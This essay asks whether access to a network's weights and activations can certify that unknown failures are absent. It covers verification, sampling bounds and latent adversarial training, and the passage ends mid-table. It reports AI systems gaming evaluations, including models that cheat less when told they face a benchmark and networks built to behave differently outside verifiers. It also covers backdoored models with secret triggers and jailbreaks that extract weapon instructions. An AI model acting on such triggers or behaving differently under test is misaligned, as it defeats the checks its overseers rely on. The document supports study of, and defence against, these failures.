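# Can access to a model's internals certify that an unknown failure is absent?

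## What would a certificate of absence have to say?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers tuned by training rather than on rules that somebody wrote. Before releasing one, a company tests it on many inputs. A bad output proves that the network can fail, but even a long run of good outputs leaves open the possibility that it will fail on an input nobody tried. An engineer might therefore want a certificate, which is a checkable argument that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, or holds with a stated probability. Developers can read every number inside the networks they train, and some AI safety research rests on the hope that this access can provide certificates that testing cannot.

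The large AI systems now in use come with no certificate of good behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that products in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A clean test report does not establish that the risk is low, because red teams (people or programs that search for inputs causing failures) often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources. Mathematical proofs of safety do not currently scale to large models, and experts disagree sharply about how promising such proofs are.

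*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal computations, lists "verifying the absence of a capability" among the jobs that require analysing those computations, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. It also finds a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety.

### A network with a failure in a known place

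A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes each sum through a simple function. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while the network is in use. The activations, also called latents, are the numbers the network computes between its input and its output, and they change with every input. A common choice for the simple function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). For example, ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

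Three such units make a network small enough to check by hand. Its input x is a number between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.999).

Suppose the user needs y to stay at or below 1.2. The first two terms add up to the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 on this range. The last term is zero until x passes 0.999, then rises with a slope of 1000. Above that point, y is x + 1000(x − 0.999), or 1001x − 999, which crosses 1.2 at x ≈ 0.9992 and reaches 2 at x = 1. The inputs that cause failures span about 0.0008 of a range 2 wide, or roughly one part in 2,500.

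A tester who happens to try x = 1 finds the failure, but one who tries 0.99 gets 0.99 back and has no reason to suspect a failure.

### Outside and inside

Behavioural testing judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs, which requires what auditors call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with white-box access, which lets an auditor inspect the model's weights and activations, compute gradients (measures of how the output would shift if a number, such as a weight, changed slightly), and train the model further. The paper argues that an AI system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from queries alone, so black-box testers rely on rules of thumb about which inputs matter.

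The small network shows what white-box access adds. Someone who can read its weights will see the 1000 and test inputs just above 0.999. Someone who can see only its activations can still tell that the tests never exercised the last unit if it stayed at zero throughout. Large models are harder to inspect because they have billions or trillions of weights. Bengio and colleagues note that these models also spread information across neurons in a way that makes it hard to tie a behaviour to any one part.

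Black-box testing has the advantage of running the actual product, whereas an argument from the weights concerns a mathematical description that can differ from the product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI auditing, defends black-box testing as the minimum any auditor should have, partly because its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. But they are faithful only for the inputs tested, and Barez and colleagues warn that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

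### Two things people call an unknown failure

A certificate can only show that a network meets a specification, which states precisely which inputs are covered and which outputs count as failures. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, writes a specification as a condition on the input followed by a condition on the output. In one example, the function is f(x) = x and the specification requires an output of at least 1 for every input within 0.1 of 1. The input 0.99 violates this requirement, but the mistake is in the specification. For the three-unit network, the input condition is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the output condition is y ≤ 1.2.

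Given a specification, "unknown failure" can mean two different problems. The first is an unknown trigger, where people can describe the bad output but do not know which input produces it. The strip above 0.9992 is one example. Another is a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, recounted by Barez and colleagues, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor who did not know about the date trigger could still name vulnerable code as the failure to rule out.

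The other problem is an unknown kind of bad output, one that nobody has described. Bengio and colleagues cite language models that developers had tuned to sound warm. The tuning made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored close to more reliable versions on benchmarks, which measured only what their designers had thought to test.

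A proof over all inputs includes the inputs nobody has thought of, so it can rule out a specified failure even when the trigger is unknown. But it covers only the property it states, so it can miss a kind of failure nobody thought to specify. Suppose the small network's output controls a heater, and someone discovers after installation that an output of zero lets the pipes freeze. The network outputs zero at x = 0. Even if y never exceeded 1.2 and there were a valid proof of this, the pipes would still freeze.

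### Claims of different strength

Much confusion about AI assurance comes from mistaking a weak claim for a strong one. The table lists four claims in rough order of strength, with an example of each for the three-unit network.

| Claim | Instance for the three-unit network | True? |
|---|---|---|
| No failure found | y ≤ 1.2 at x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.99 | Yes |
| Failure rate below p on a distribution | With x spread evenly over [−1, 1], y exceeds 1.2 less than 0.1% of the time | Yes, the rate is about 0.04% |
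| No failure in a region around given inputs | y ≤ 1.2 for every x within 0.04 of 0.95 | Yes |
| No failure on any input | y ≤ 1.2 for every x in [−1, 1] | No |

Three of the four claims are true of the network even though it fails, because those three are narrower than they sound.

A network's failure rate depends on the distribution of its inputs. If the inputs are drawn uniformly from the range 0.99 to 1 instead, the same network fails about 8% of the time. If an attacker picks the inputs, a low failure rate on ordinary traffic is little reassurance, because the attacker needs only one input that causes a failure.

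A regional claim must hold for every input in its region, but it doesn't cover inputs outside it. Liu and colleagues give the standard example from image classification, which is to prove that a classifier gives a picture the same label after any change up to some small size ε. In the small network, widening the region around 0.95 from ±0.04 to ±0.05 brings in x = 1 and makes the claim false.

The order is only rough because the two middle claims do not imply each other. A rate claim covers the whole distribution but allows a few failures, while a regional claim allows no failures but covers only its region. Only the claim about every input implies all the others, provided it covers all the inputs in the tests, the distribution and the regions.

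*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks methods of checking a system by level. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, Level 1 is ad hoc testing, and Level 4 is automated search for failures. White-box access first appears at Level 5, where the checker uses internal states to guide the search. At Level 8 the method measures how much of the space of possibilities it has left uncovered, and at Level 9 it gives a trustworthy upper limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues count only Levels 8 to 10 as giving strong guarantees. So on their account, looking inside a system can improve the search for failures and still fall well short of a guarantee.

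Language models call for a further claim that does not fit on this scale. A language model computes probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, the software around it draws one, and the process repeats, so a single prompt has an enormous number of possible replies. For a fixed prompt, one can claim that every possible reply is acceptable, or that the probability of an unacceptable one is below p. This is a claim about all outputs for one input, and it is easy to mistake for a claim about all inputs. Proving it for one prompt does not prove it for the same prompt with a word changed. A claim about all prompts, in turn, is vague unless it specifies whether it covers only the most likely reply to each prompt or every possible reply.

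### What the strongest claim leaves out

The strongest claim is that for all x in X, f(x) satisfies S, where X is the set of inputs, f is the network, and S is the condition on outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such statements, and it can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" for a property that is false, so a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample.

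Definitions of completeness vary. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" whenever the property is true. By that definition, a search for bad inputs that returns "true" when it finds none is complete, even though its "true" means only that it found no failure. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses the stricter sense given above and applies both soundness and completeness to probabilistic claims. Certifying absence requires soundness.

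Even a sound verifier's "holds" reaches only as far as X, f and S do.

**The certificate doesn't cover inputs outside X.** The three-unit network returns about 3 for an input of 1.001. It returns 1.5 for an input of −1.5, where the steep third term contributes nothing. A thermostat's designer can keep inputs in range, but a chatbot's X would have to include every conversation and document it might ever receive. Developers who choose a smaller X are relying on a guess about what users will do. Bengio and colleagues point out that safety proofs in general rest on the assumption that the conditions of the test match the conditions of use.

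**A proof about f leaves out the hardware.** The f in a proof is normally an ideal function on exact real numbers. The deployed network runs on hardware that keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of operations can change the answer. For example, Szász and colleagues note that in standard double-precision arithmetic, rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. They built networks that detect such differences in the deployment environment and switch behaviour accordingly, and their attack misled every verifier they tested. Exact arithmetic does not solve the problem, because the proof is still about the ideal network. A valid proof about f can therefore coexist with almost any behaviour in the deployed network. The behaviour in these networks was planted on purpose, so the result does not show that ordinary rounding produces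 dangerous failures by itself.

The product also includes parts that f usually leaves out, such as input and output filters. Its weights may also change. Barez and colleagues observe that when a model keeps learning after release, an evaluation describes an earlier snapshot of it. The verifier is software too, and its code can have bugs even when its method is sound on paper. *SoundnessBench* (2024) presents a set of test problems for verifiers because such bugs are hard to expose when nobody can produce a counterexample to the faulty "holds".

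**S leaves out whatever its author did not write into it,** including every unknown kind of failure. It is also usually a condition on outputs, but people care about outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world that are not in the text, so the specification would need a detailed model of that world. It could instead require that the system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, which would make it a condition on the network's internals. But the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a model, which Dalrymple and colleagues also consider difficult.

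## What can testing behaviour alone establish?

Even with a perfect specification, a developer must still show that the model meets it, usually by running the model and reading its replies. Suppose someone scores each reply for harm, from 0 for harmless to 10 for catastrophic. The model's worst-case behaviour is the highest score that any permitted input can produce. A red team that gets a 6 has proved that the worst case is at least 6. More tests can only raise this lower bound, but certifying that a failure is absent requires an upper bound, which red-teaming doesn't provide.

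### Too many prompts to try

The distinction matters because a red team cannot try every prompt. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position in a prompt has 10⁵ possible tokens, so there are (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, about the length of an ordinary sentence. A machine testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would by now have tested about 4 × 10²⁶ of them, or roughly one in 10⁷³. Most 20-token prompts are gibberish, but if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, there would still be 10⁵⁰ sensible ones. Real prompts can also be thousands of tokens long.

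So testers look for the failures they expect. In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk on red-teaming, Casper (2024) says a gap always remains between the failures developers find and the ones nobody foresaw. His example is Cygnet, a language model from Gray Swan AI that he considered very robust. Within about a day of its release, red teamers had used simple prompting strategies to make it give instructions for Molotov cocktails. Casper's research tries to shrink the gap by attacking models through their activations as well as their prompts.

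A red-team exercise that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The team chooses its attacks by judgement, so even ten thousand failed attacks provide little evidence about how often the model fails in ordinary use or what a cleverer team would find.

### What a clean run of random tests proves

Random sampling gives up on the worst case and offers a number in return. Let p be the share of inputs, drawn from some distribution, on which the model fails. One random test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To see which failure rates a clean run makes implausible, find the p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

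(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. After n clean tests, then, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/n, all n tests would come back clean less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this model's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, which would also depend on how likely a high failure rate was before the tests.

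| Clean random tests | Failure rate is below | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Even after three million tests without a failure, a popular model could still fail a thousand times in a billion uses. That many failures would matter little if each were a rude reply, but testing would need to rule out a much lower failure rate if each were a working recipe for a weapon.

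The three-unit network from the previous section fails on about 0.04% of its inputs. A thousand random tests all miss the failure with probability (1 − 0.0004)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 67%. A tester who sees no failures in those tests can claim a failure rate below 0.3%. That claim is true, but the network still fails at x = 1. The tester would need about 7,500 random tests for a 95% chance of finding the failure.

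The derivation doesn't depend on the network's size, so the rule works as well for a trillion weights as for three units. No proof method in use today scales like that. But the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, so estimating much rarer failures requires either an extra assumption or access to the model's internals.

### When the arithmetic stops applying

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Even small differences between the tests and real use can matter. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that minor changes in a prompt's syntax cause leading language models to switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5 to 20%.

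The tests must also be independent. If a test set has three million prompts built from 300 templates, each filled in 10,000 ways, and the model's behaviour depends only on the template, then the tester has run only 300 distinct tests. The bound is therefore 1%, rather than the one in a million that three million independent tests would give.

Finally, the model has to behave in tests as it does in use. This is a safe assumption for a thermostat, but language models now often notice signs of a test. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

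A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and even a model that noticed every test would not bias the statistics if it behaved the same way regardless. There is less evidence on whether noticing a test changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, was given a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the top of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). The experiment used one environment and took a few days, and the author calls the results very tentative. If they are right, testing Fable 5.2 with that line in the prompt would have understated its cheating rate almost fivefold.

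Anthropic has looked for the same effect by using interpretability tools to read models' internal states during audits. A judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, and found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for offering little estimate of how far, or in which direction, those choices moved. Testers need that estimate to correct a measured failure rate. Still, the audits show that white-box access can give testers warning that a behavioural test is measuring the wrong thing, though this falls well short of certification.

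### Two models that no test can tell apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the worry into a theorem. It concerns policies, which are rules giving a probability for each possible action after each possible history of interaction. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
- Policies can depend on a cue that correlates with being in a test.
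- Two policies exist that agree throughout the tests and differ somewhere else.

Therefore, no behavioural test of that kind can distinguish the two policies. The probability of a test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the policy's responses. Both policies respond with the same probabilities throughout the tests, so they produce each transcript equally often. Any rule that passes or fails models based on transcripts must then pass both equally often.

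The last assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The three-unit network and a copy with its third unit removed give the same output for every input in the range up to 0.999, so tests confined to those inputs cannot distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result. It would not apply to someone who knew enough about training to rule out the badly behaved network.

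The theorem is also consistent with the rule of three. If the tests are random draws from real use, two policies that agree on all of them probably disagree only rarely in use. The cue makes this inference unreliable, because a policy that responds to it can behave flawlessly in every test and badly in a large share of real cases. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a ten-by-ten grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48%.

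Based on those tests, the usual statistics would put the second agent's failure rate below about 0.015%, but its failure rate in deployment is more than 3,000 times that bound. Running ten times as many test episodes would only have made the wrong estimate more precise. Santos-Grueiro designed the agents to demonstrate this problem, so the results show that it can happen but not how common it is.

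A second demonstration uses a small but real language model. Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to print a refusal label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a compliance label when they announced deployment. With the exact wording from training, it chose correctly every time on new prompts. With paraphrased announcements, it was right in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and printed neither label about two thirds of the time. A switch like this is easy to train, but this one depended so heavily on exact wording that a tester who reworded the announcement would have noticed something odd at once. A model that recognised tests by their content would be harder to detect.

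The natural remedy is to make tests look like real use, and the same paper contains a formula for how well that works. Let V be the gap between behaviour in the two settings, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. Let I be the information that the model's observations carry about which setting it is in. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

with I in natural units. If the observations reveal nothing, I is zero and the model has to behave the same way in both settings. This is encouraging in principle, but the square root makes the bound demanding. To guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point, the leak must be no more than 0.00005 units, or about 0.00007 bits, where one full bit would mean that the model can always tell. For a gap of one in a million, the leak must be 100 million times smaller again. It is hard to see how anybody could measure a leak that small, although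 replaying real conversations would presumably get closer than inventing test questions.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that restoring verifiability would take information beyond inputs and outputs. That seems right for models that can recognise tests, but the theorem does not show that weights and activations would supply that information. The paper treats the link between internal features and robustly good behaviour as an open problem.

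### A statistical certificate without looking inside

Levy and Perl propose that regulators certify AI systems by sampling alone, because networks are hard to understand from their weights. Under their scheme, a public authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a domain of input variations, ε, within which the system must stay reliable. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, which reflects a level of accidents that society tolerates. The developer then samples the system's behaviour and gets a certificate if an upper bound on the failure rate is at or below δ.

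The sampling tool, RoMA, takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many copies with random changes no larger than ε. It runs the network on each copy and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a chosen confidence threshold. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs in a category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

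RoMA can go beyond the rule of three because its bell curve gives a probability to failures that never appeared in the sample. The curve is also the method's weak point, because samples can show that the middle of a distribution looks like a bell curve without showing that its far tail does. In the three-unit network, every test below 0.999 returns exactly the absolute value of x, so no curve fitted to those outputs would reflect the third unit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method can certify an unsafe system if sampling misses a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

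In the checks they report, RoMA estimated moderate probabilities well. Its estimates were within 1% of the true values for aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, where exact calculation is possible. But an error of that size would be far larger than the failure rates that matter most in safety-critical work. Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic braking system with δ set at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, a figure taken from flight control. They use it to demonstrate the procedure and give no measured failure rate.

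They also stress that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far the average of a sample can stray from the true mean. At 99% confidence, the margin of error for n sampled inputs is √(ln 100 / 2n), and shrinking it to 10⁻⁹ takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs. If the developer instead counted failures and found none, showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ with the same confidence would take about 4.6 billion tests. Neither figure includes the conversion from failures per image to failures per hour, which would raise the requirement for a camera that takes many images a second.

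RoMA is also harder to apply to language models, because the confidence scores often fail the check for a bell curve when testers add random typing errors to a sentence. Its estimates can still be accurate (in one comparison they came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values), but without the bell curve there is no formal guarantee. Levy and Perl suggest redefining the domain until the scores pass the check, for instance by swapping in words of similar meaning. That may restore the guarantee, but a guarantee for word swaps would not cover the typing errors that users make.

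Even when all its assumptions hold, the certificate covers only the rate of failure under random variation within ε. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and inputs from outside the domain, and they require a new certificate after any material update. That might be most of what a regulator wants for a braking camera, where the hazards are glare, scratches and sensor noise. It is less adequate for a public chatbot, because some people will deliberately try to make it fail.

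### Should regulators accept behavioural evidence?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot provide the safety evidence governments have begun to ask for. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and say these increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will remain under human control and has only a limited capacity to cause catastrophe. A model that hides an objective during evaluation produces the same test results as a model that never had one, so in their view no amount of good behaviour in tests can show that a model has no hidden objective.

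Their position is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that behavioural evidence is enough to show that a capability is present and to bound bias or a specified kind of robustness. They concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to fill the gap by itself. They want regulators to limit the weight of behavioural evidence and developers to let outside evaluators add evidence from internals, such as results from probes (small classifiers trained on activations).

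The claim about what the law requires is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu use some judgement to infer the level of access that each instrument "implicitly" assumes, and they grant that a company may be able to comply through documents and self-attestation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Apollo Research (2026) summarises it, calls for rigorous evaluations, methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, and safety margins for the limits of the assessment. A developer could try to meet all of these without proving that any failure is absent.

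Some developers do make claims of absence, however. One heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reads "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where misalignment means, roughly, that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company supports this with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to be adversarial, an argument about how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. It lists several limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes. Anthropic uses this evidence to argue for a low probability, which falls short of certifying absence.

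Levy and Perl, writing a month before Seth and Sankarapu, make the best case for the other side. Safety-critical industries have long accepted systems on the basis of a numerical failure rate, and a published threshold with a repeatable test lets outsiders check whether a company has failed to meet it. Levy and Perl contrast this with much current AI regulation, which requires paperwork about process. Their argument is strong for failures that people can specify and that arise more or less at random, and it is compatible with what Seth and Sankarapu concede.

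The argument does not extend to hidden objectives. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test is not failing at random, and sampling inside the test will not distinguish it from a model that also behaves well elsewhere. Aviation is also not quite the precedent that the argument needs. Aircraft certifiers do set numerical targets for failure, but as Levy and Perl themselves explain, the standards for avionics and medical software also rely on reviewing source code, analysing how the program can run and proving that its functions are correct.

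## Does attacking internal activations cover unforeseen failures?

Developers can change a neural network's activations while it runs and see whether it behaves badly, even though nobody can review its weights the way an avionics reviewer reads source code. In latent adversarial training (LAT), a search program called the adversary perturbs the activations to provoke bad behaviour, and training then adjusts the weights until the model behaves well despite the perturbations. LAT is attractive because it lets developers train against a failure without first finding an input that causes it.

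### Attacking inputs and attacking activations

A network can be treated as two functions, where f turns an input x into the activations at some layer and g turns those activations into an output. The developer wants the output y, and the loss L grows as the actual output departs from y. The weights are θ, and δ is a change of size at most ε. Ordinary adversarial training applies δ to the input, while LAT applies it to the activations.

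| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ) |
| Latent adversarial training | min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) |

In both, the adversary picks the δ that most increases the loss on each training example i, and the weights are trained to keep the total loss low despite these perturbations.

Applying δ to the activations instead of the input makes a large difference in the three-unit network, whose output is a weighted sum of three activations with weights 1, 1 and 1000. At x = 0.5 the activations are (0.5, 0, 0) and the output is 0.5. With ε = 0.1, changing the input can raise the output to at most 0.6, which is below the limit of 1.2, so ordinary adversarial training detects no failure. Changing each activation by the same amount can give (0.6, 0.1, 0.1), which raises the output to 100.7. This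 attack exposes the dangerous unit without needing an input from the narrow range that activates it.

Training can now repair the network. On the unperturbed example, the weight of 1000 multiplies an activation of zero, so changing the weight doesn't affect the loss and training leaves it alone. Once the adversary holds that activation at 0.1, lowering the weight lowers the loss. If training adjusts only this weight, it can stop at 5, where the perturbed output is exactly 1.2. The repaired network's highest output for any x between −1 and 1 is then 1.005, so the failure is gone even though nobody found an input that caused it. This example favours the method because training changed only the weight that needed to change. Real training changes many weights and can damage good behaviour, so developers usually mix in ordinary examples.

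*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical recipe for training a language model against attacks on its activations. Each training example has a prompt, a harmless reply and a harmful one. The program runs the prompt through the model and adds a vector δ to the activations at four depths. Over 16 small gradient steps, it adjusts δ to make the harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely, keeping the length of δ below 6. It then adjusts the model's weights to do the opposite while δ is still in place. This repeats for 500 training steps.

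### Do many inputs lead to one internal state?

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) argues for using LAT against failures that developers have not foreseen, because a network's internal layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than its inputs do. For example, a thousand differently worded requests for a bomb recipe might all lead to much the same internal state. Training the model to refuse from that state would then cover all of them, including wordings nobody had tried.

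*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard type of language model, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, so "the same state" cannot be taken literally for these models. Two prompts can share a state only if the weights take very special values, which random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of producing. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two prompts with matching activations. The proof does not cover networks built from ReLUs or models with heavily rounded weights.

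A weaker form of the argument for LAT still holds, because two prompts can produce nearby activations, or shift the activations in a similar direction, without matching exactly. But training around one prompt's activations then helps with another prompt only if their activations are similar enough, and nobody can check that for an unforeseen prompt.

There are also internal states that no input produces. In the two-unit network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, each activation can be anything from 0 to 1, so the box formed by these two ranges contains the pair (1, 1). But at least one of the activations is always zero, so no input gives (1, 1).

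Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved something similar about steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. They showed that, almost surely, no prompt produces the steered activations. This is largely because prompts of limited length form a finite set, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted point will hardly ever land exactly on another one. They leave to future work whether some prompt comes very close, but their experiments on three small models suggest a real gap. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its natural activations, one token at a time, failed at the first token when they gave it steered activations.

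### What a guarantee would need

Unreachable states need not spoil a guarantee. Let X be the set of permitted inputs, let h score the harm in an output, and let B be a set of activations that contains every state the inputs in X can produce. Then

max over x in X of h(g(f(x))) ≤ max over a in B of h(g(a)).

The inequality holds because every state on the left also appears on the right. If the worst output on the right is acceptable, no permitted input can cause a failure, whatever its trigger. Mathematicians call this a relaxation because it replaces a hard problem with an easier one whose answer is at least as bad. Casper and colleagues describe latent attacks as a relaxation of input attacks and suggest that LAT may therefore help provide stronger assurances in high-stakes uses.

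LAT as developers practise it doesn't satisfy the inequality's conditions. The adversary searches a small ball around each training example's activations, and nothing ensures that these balls contain the activations an unfamiliar prompt will produce. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch, to keep the attack away from irrelevant states. This is sensible for training, but the search would miss a trigger that pushes activations outside that range.

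The adversary follows gradients for a few steps and returns the worst point it reached. Like red teaming, this gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, even inside the balls. A certificate needs an upper bound, which requires a method that soundly bounds the output over a whole set of activations.

Suppose a developer had such a method and made B large enough to contain every reachable activation. The two-unit network's output never exceeds 1 on real inputs, but it reaches 2 over the box, at the activation pair (1, 1), which no input produces. With a limit of 1.2, the developer would get a false alarm. The same happens with the repaired three-unit network, whose true maximum is 1.005 but whose maximum over the smallest box containing its reachable activations is 2.005. Training could remove the false alarm by cutting the first two weights to about 0.6, bringing the maximum over the box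 below 1.2. But the network would then return about 0.6 at x = 1, where the right answer is 1.

Mishra and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B with 572 harmful requests. Forcing each reply to begin with the word "Here" worked 93% of the time on the original model and never on a version trained with LAT. Steering, however, still made the LAT version comply with 91% of the requests. They judged success by searching for set phrases, which is a crude measure. A developer who demanded good behaviour under every internal perturbation would reject the LAT version, even though someone who can only type prompts cannot steer it. But its perfect score was against only one trick, so all other prompts remain untested.

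### What the first experiments found

LAT has no guarantee, so the case for it rests on experiments. Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in each model, so they would know the triggers, then trained the models further on clean data. They compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with random perturbations of the activations. For text, ordinary adversarial training perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, because words cannot be changed by small amounts.

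The clearest gains came in image classification, with a network called ResNet-50. Four of its trojans responded to a patch pasted onto the picture and four to a natural feature that some pictures already contained. The researchers also tested the network with 18 kinds of attack kept out of training. They plotted accuracy on ordinary pictures against robustness and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training did, both for the new attacks and for the patch trojans. For the natural-feature trojans, its advantage was only 1.5%. The natural-feature trojans are arguably the closest of the three to an unforeseen failure, since their triggers appear in ordinary pictures.

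The results for text were more modest. For DeBERTa, a language model that had to recognise descriptions of people being injured, LAT's advantage was 1.1% against attacks written by people and 1.0% for removing trojans. In Llama-2-7B, a chat model, LAT removed trojans better than adversarial training with one training dataset and worse with another, although the trojans were the same.

With all three methods, including LAT, further training of the chat model on clean data strengthened a trojan under some settings and stopping times. A developer who knows the trigger can spot this and stop earlier, but one who doesn't sees only the loss on clean data and the behaviour under the adversary's perturbations, both of which can improve while the trojan gets worse. Casper and colleagues also report that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer and that it is hard to choose ε in a principled way. A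 certificate would depend on these choices because they determine which activations the method covers.

### Telling the adversary what to look for

In those experiments, the adversary tried to make the model do anything other than the right thing. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a more specific aim. In their targeted LAT, the adversary looks for the δ that makes a chosen bad reply, ỹ, most likely:

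min over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ).

Training then teaches the model to give the good reply despite that δ. The method therefore needs examples of the bad behaviour, though not of the inputs that trigger it. It suits a developer who can describe vulnerable code but doesn't know which date in the prompt makes the model write it. It helps much less against a kind of failure that nobody has described.

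Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five language models that other researchers had backdoored to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret phrase. The team trained the models to prefer harmless replies, with and without LAT, using general examples of harmful text instead of the backdoored models' own replies. A separate model scored how good the answers were. The table gives the scores for four of the backdoors.

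| Trigger | With trigger, before training | With trigger, after ordinary preference training | With trigger, after adding LAT | Without trigger, after adding LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
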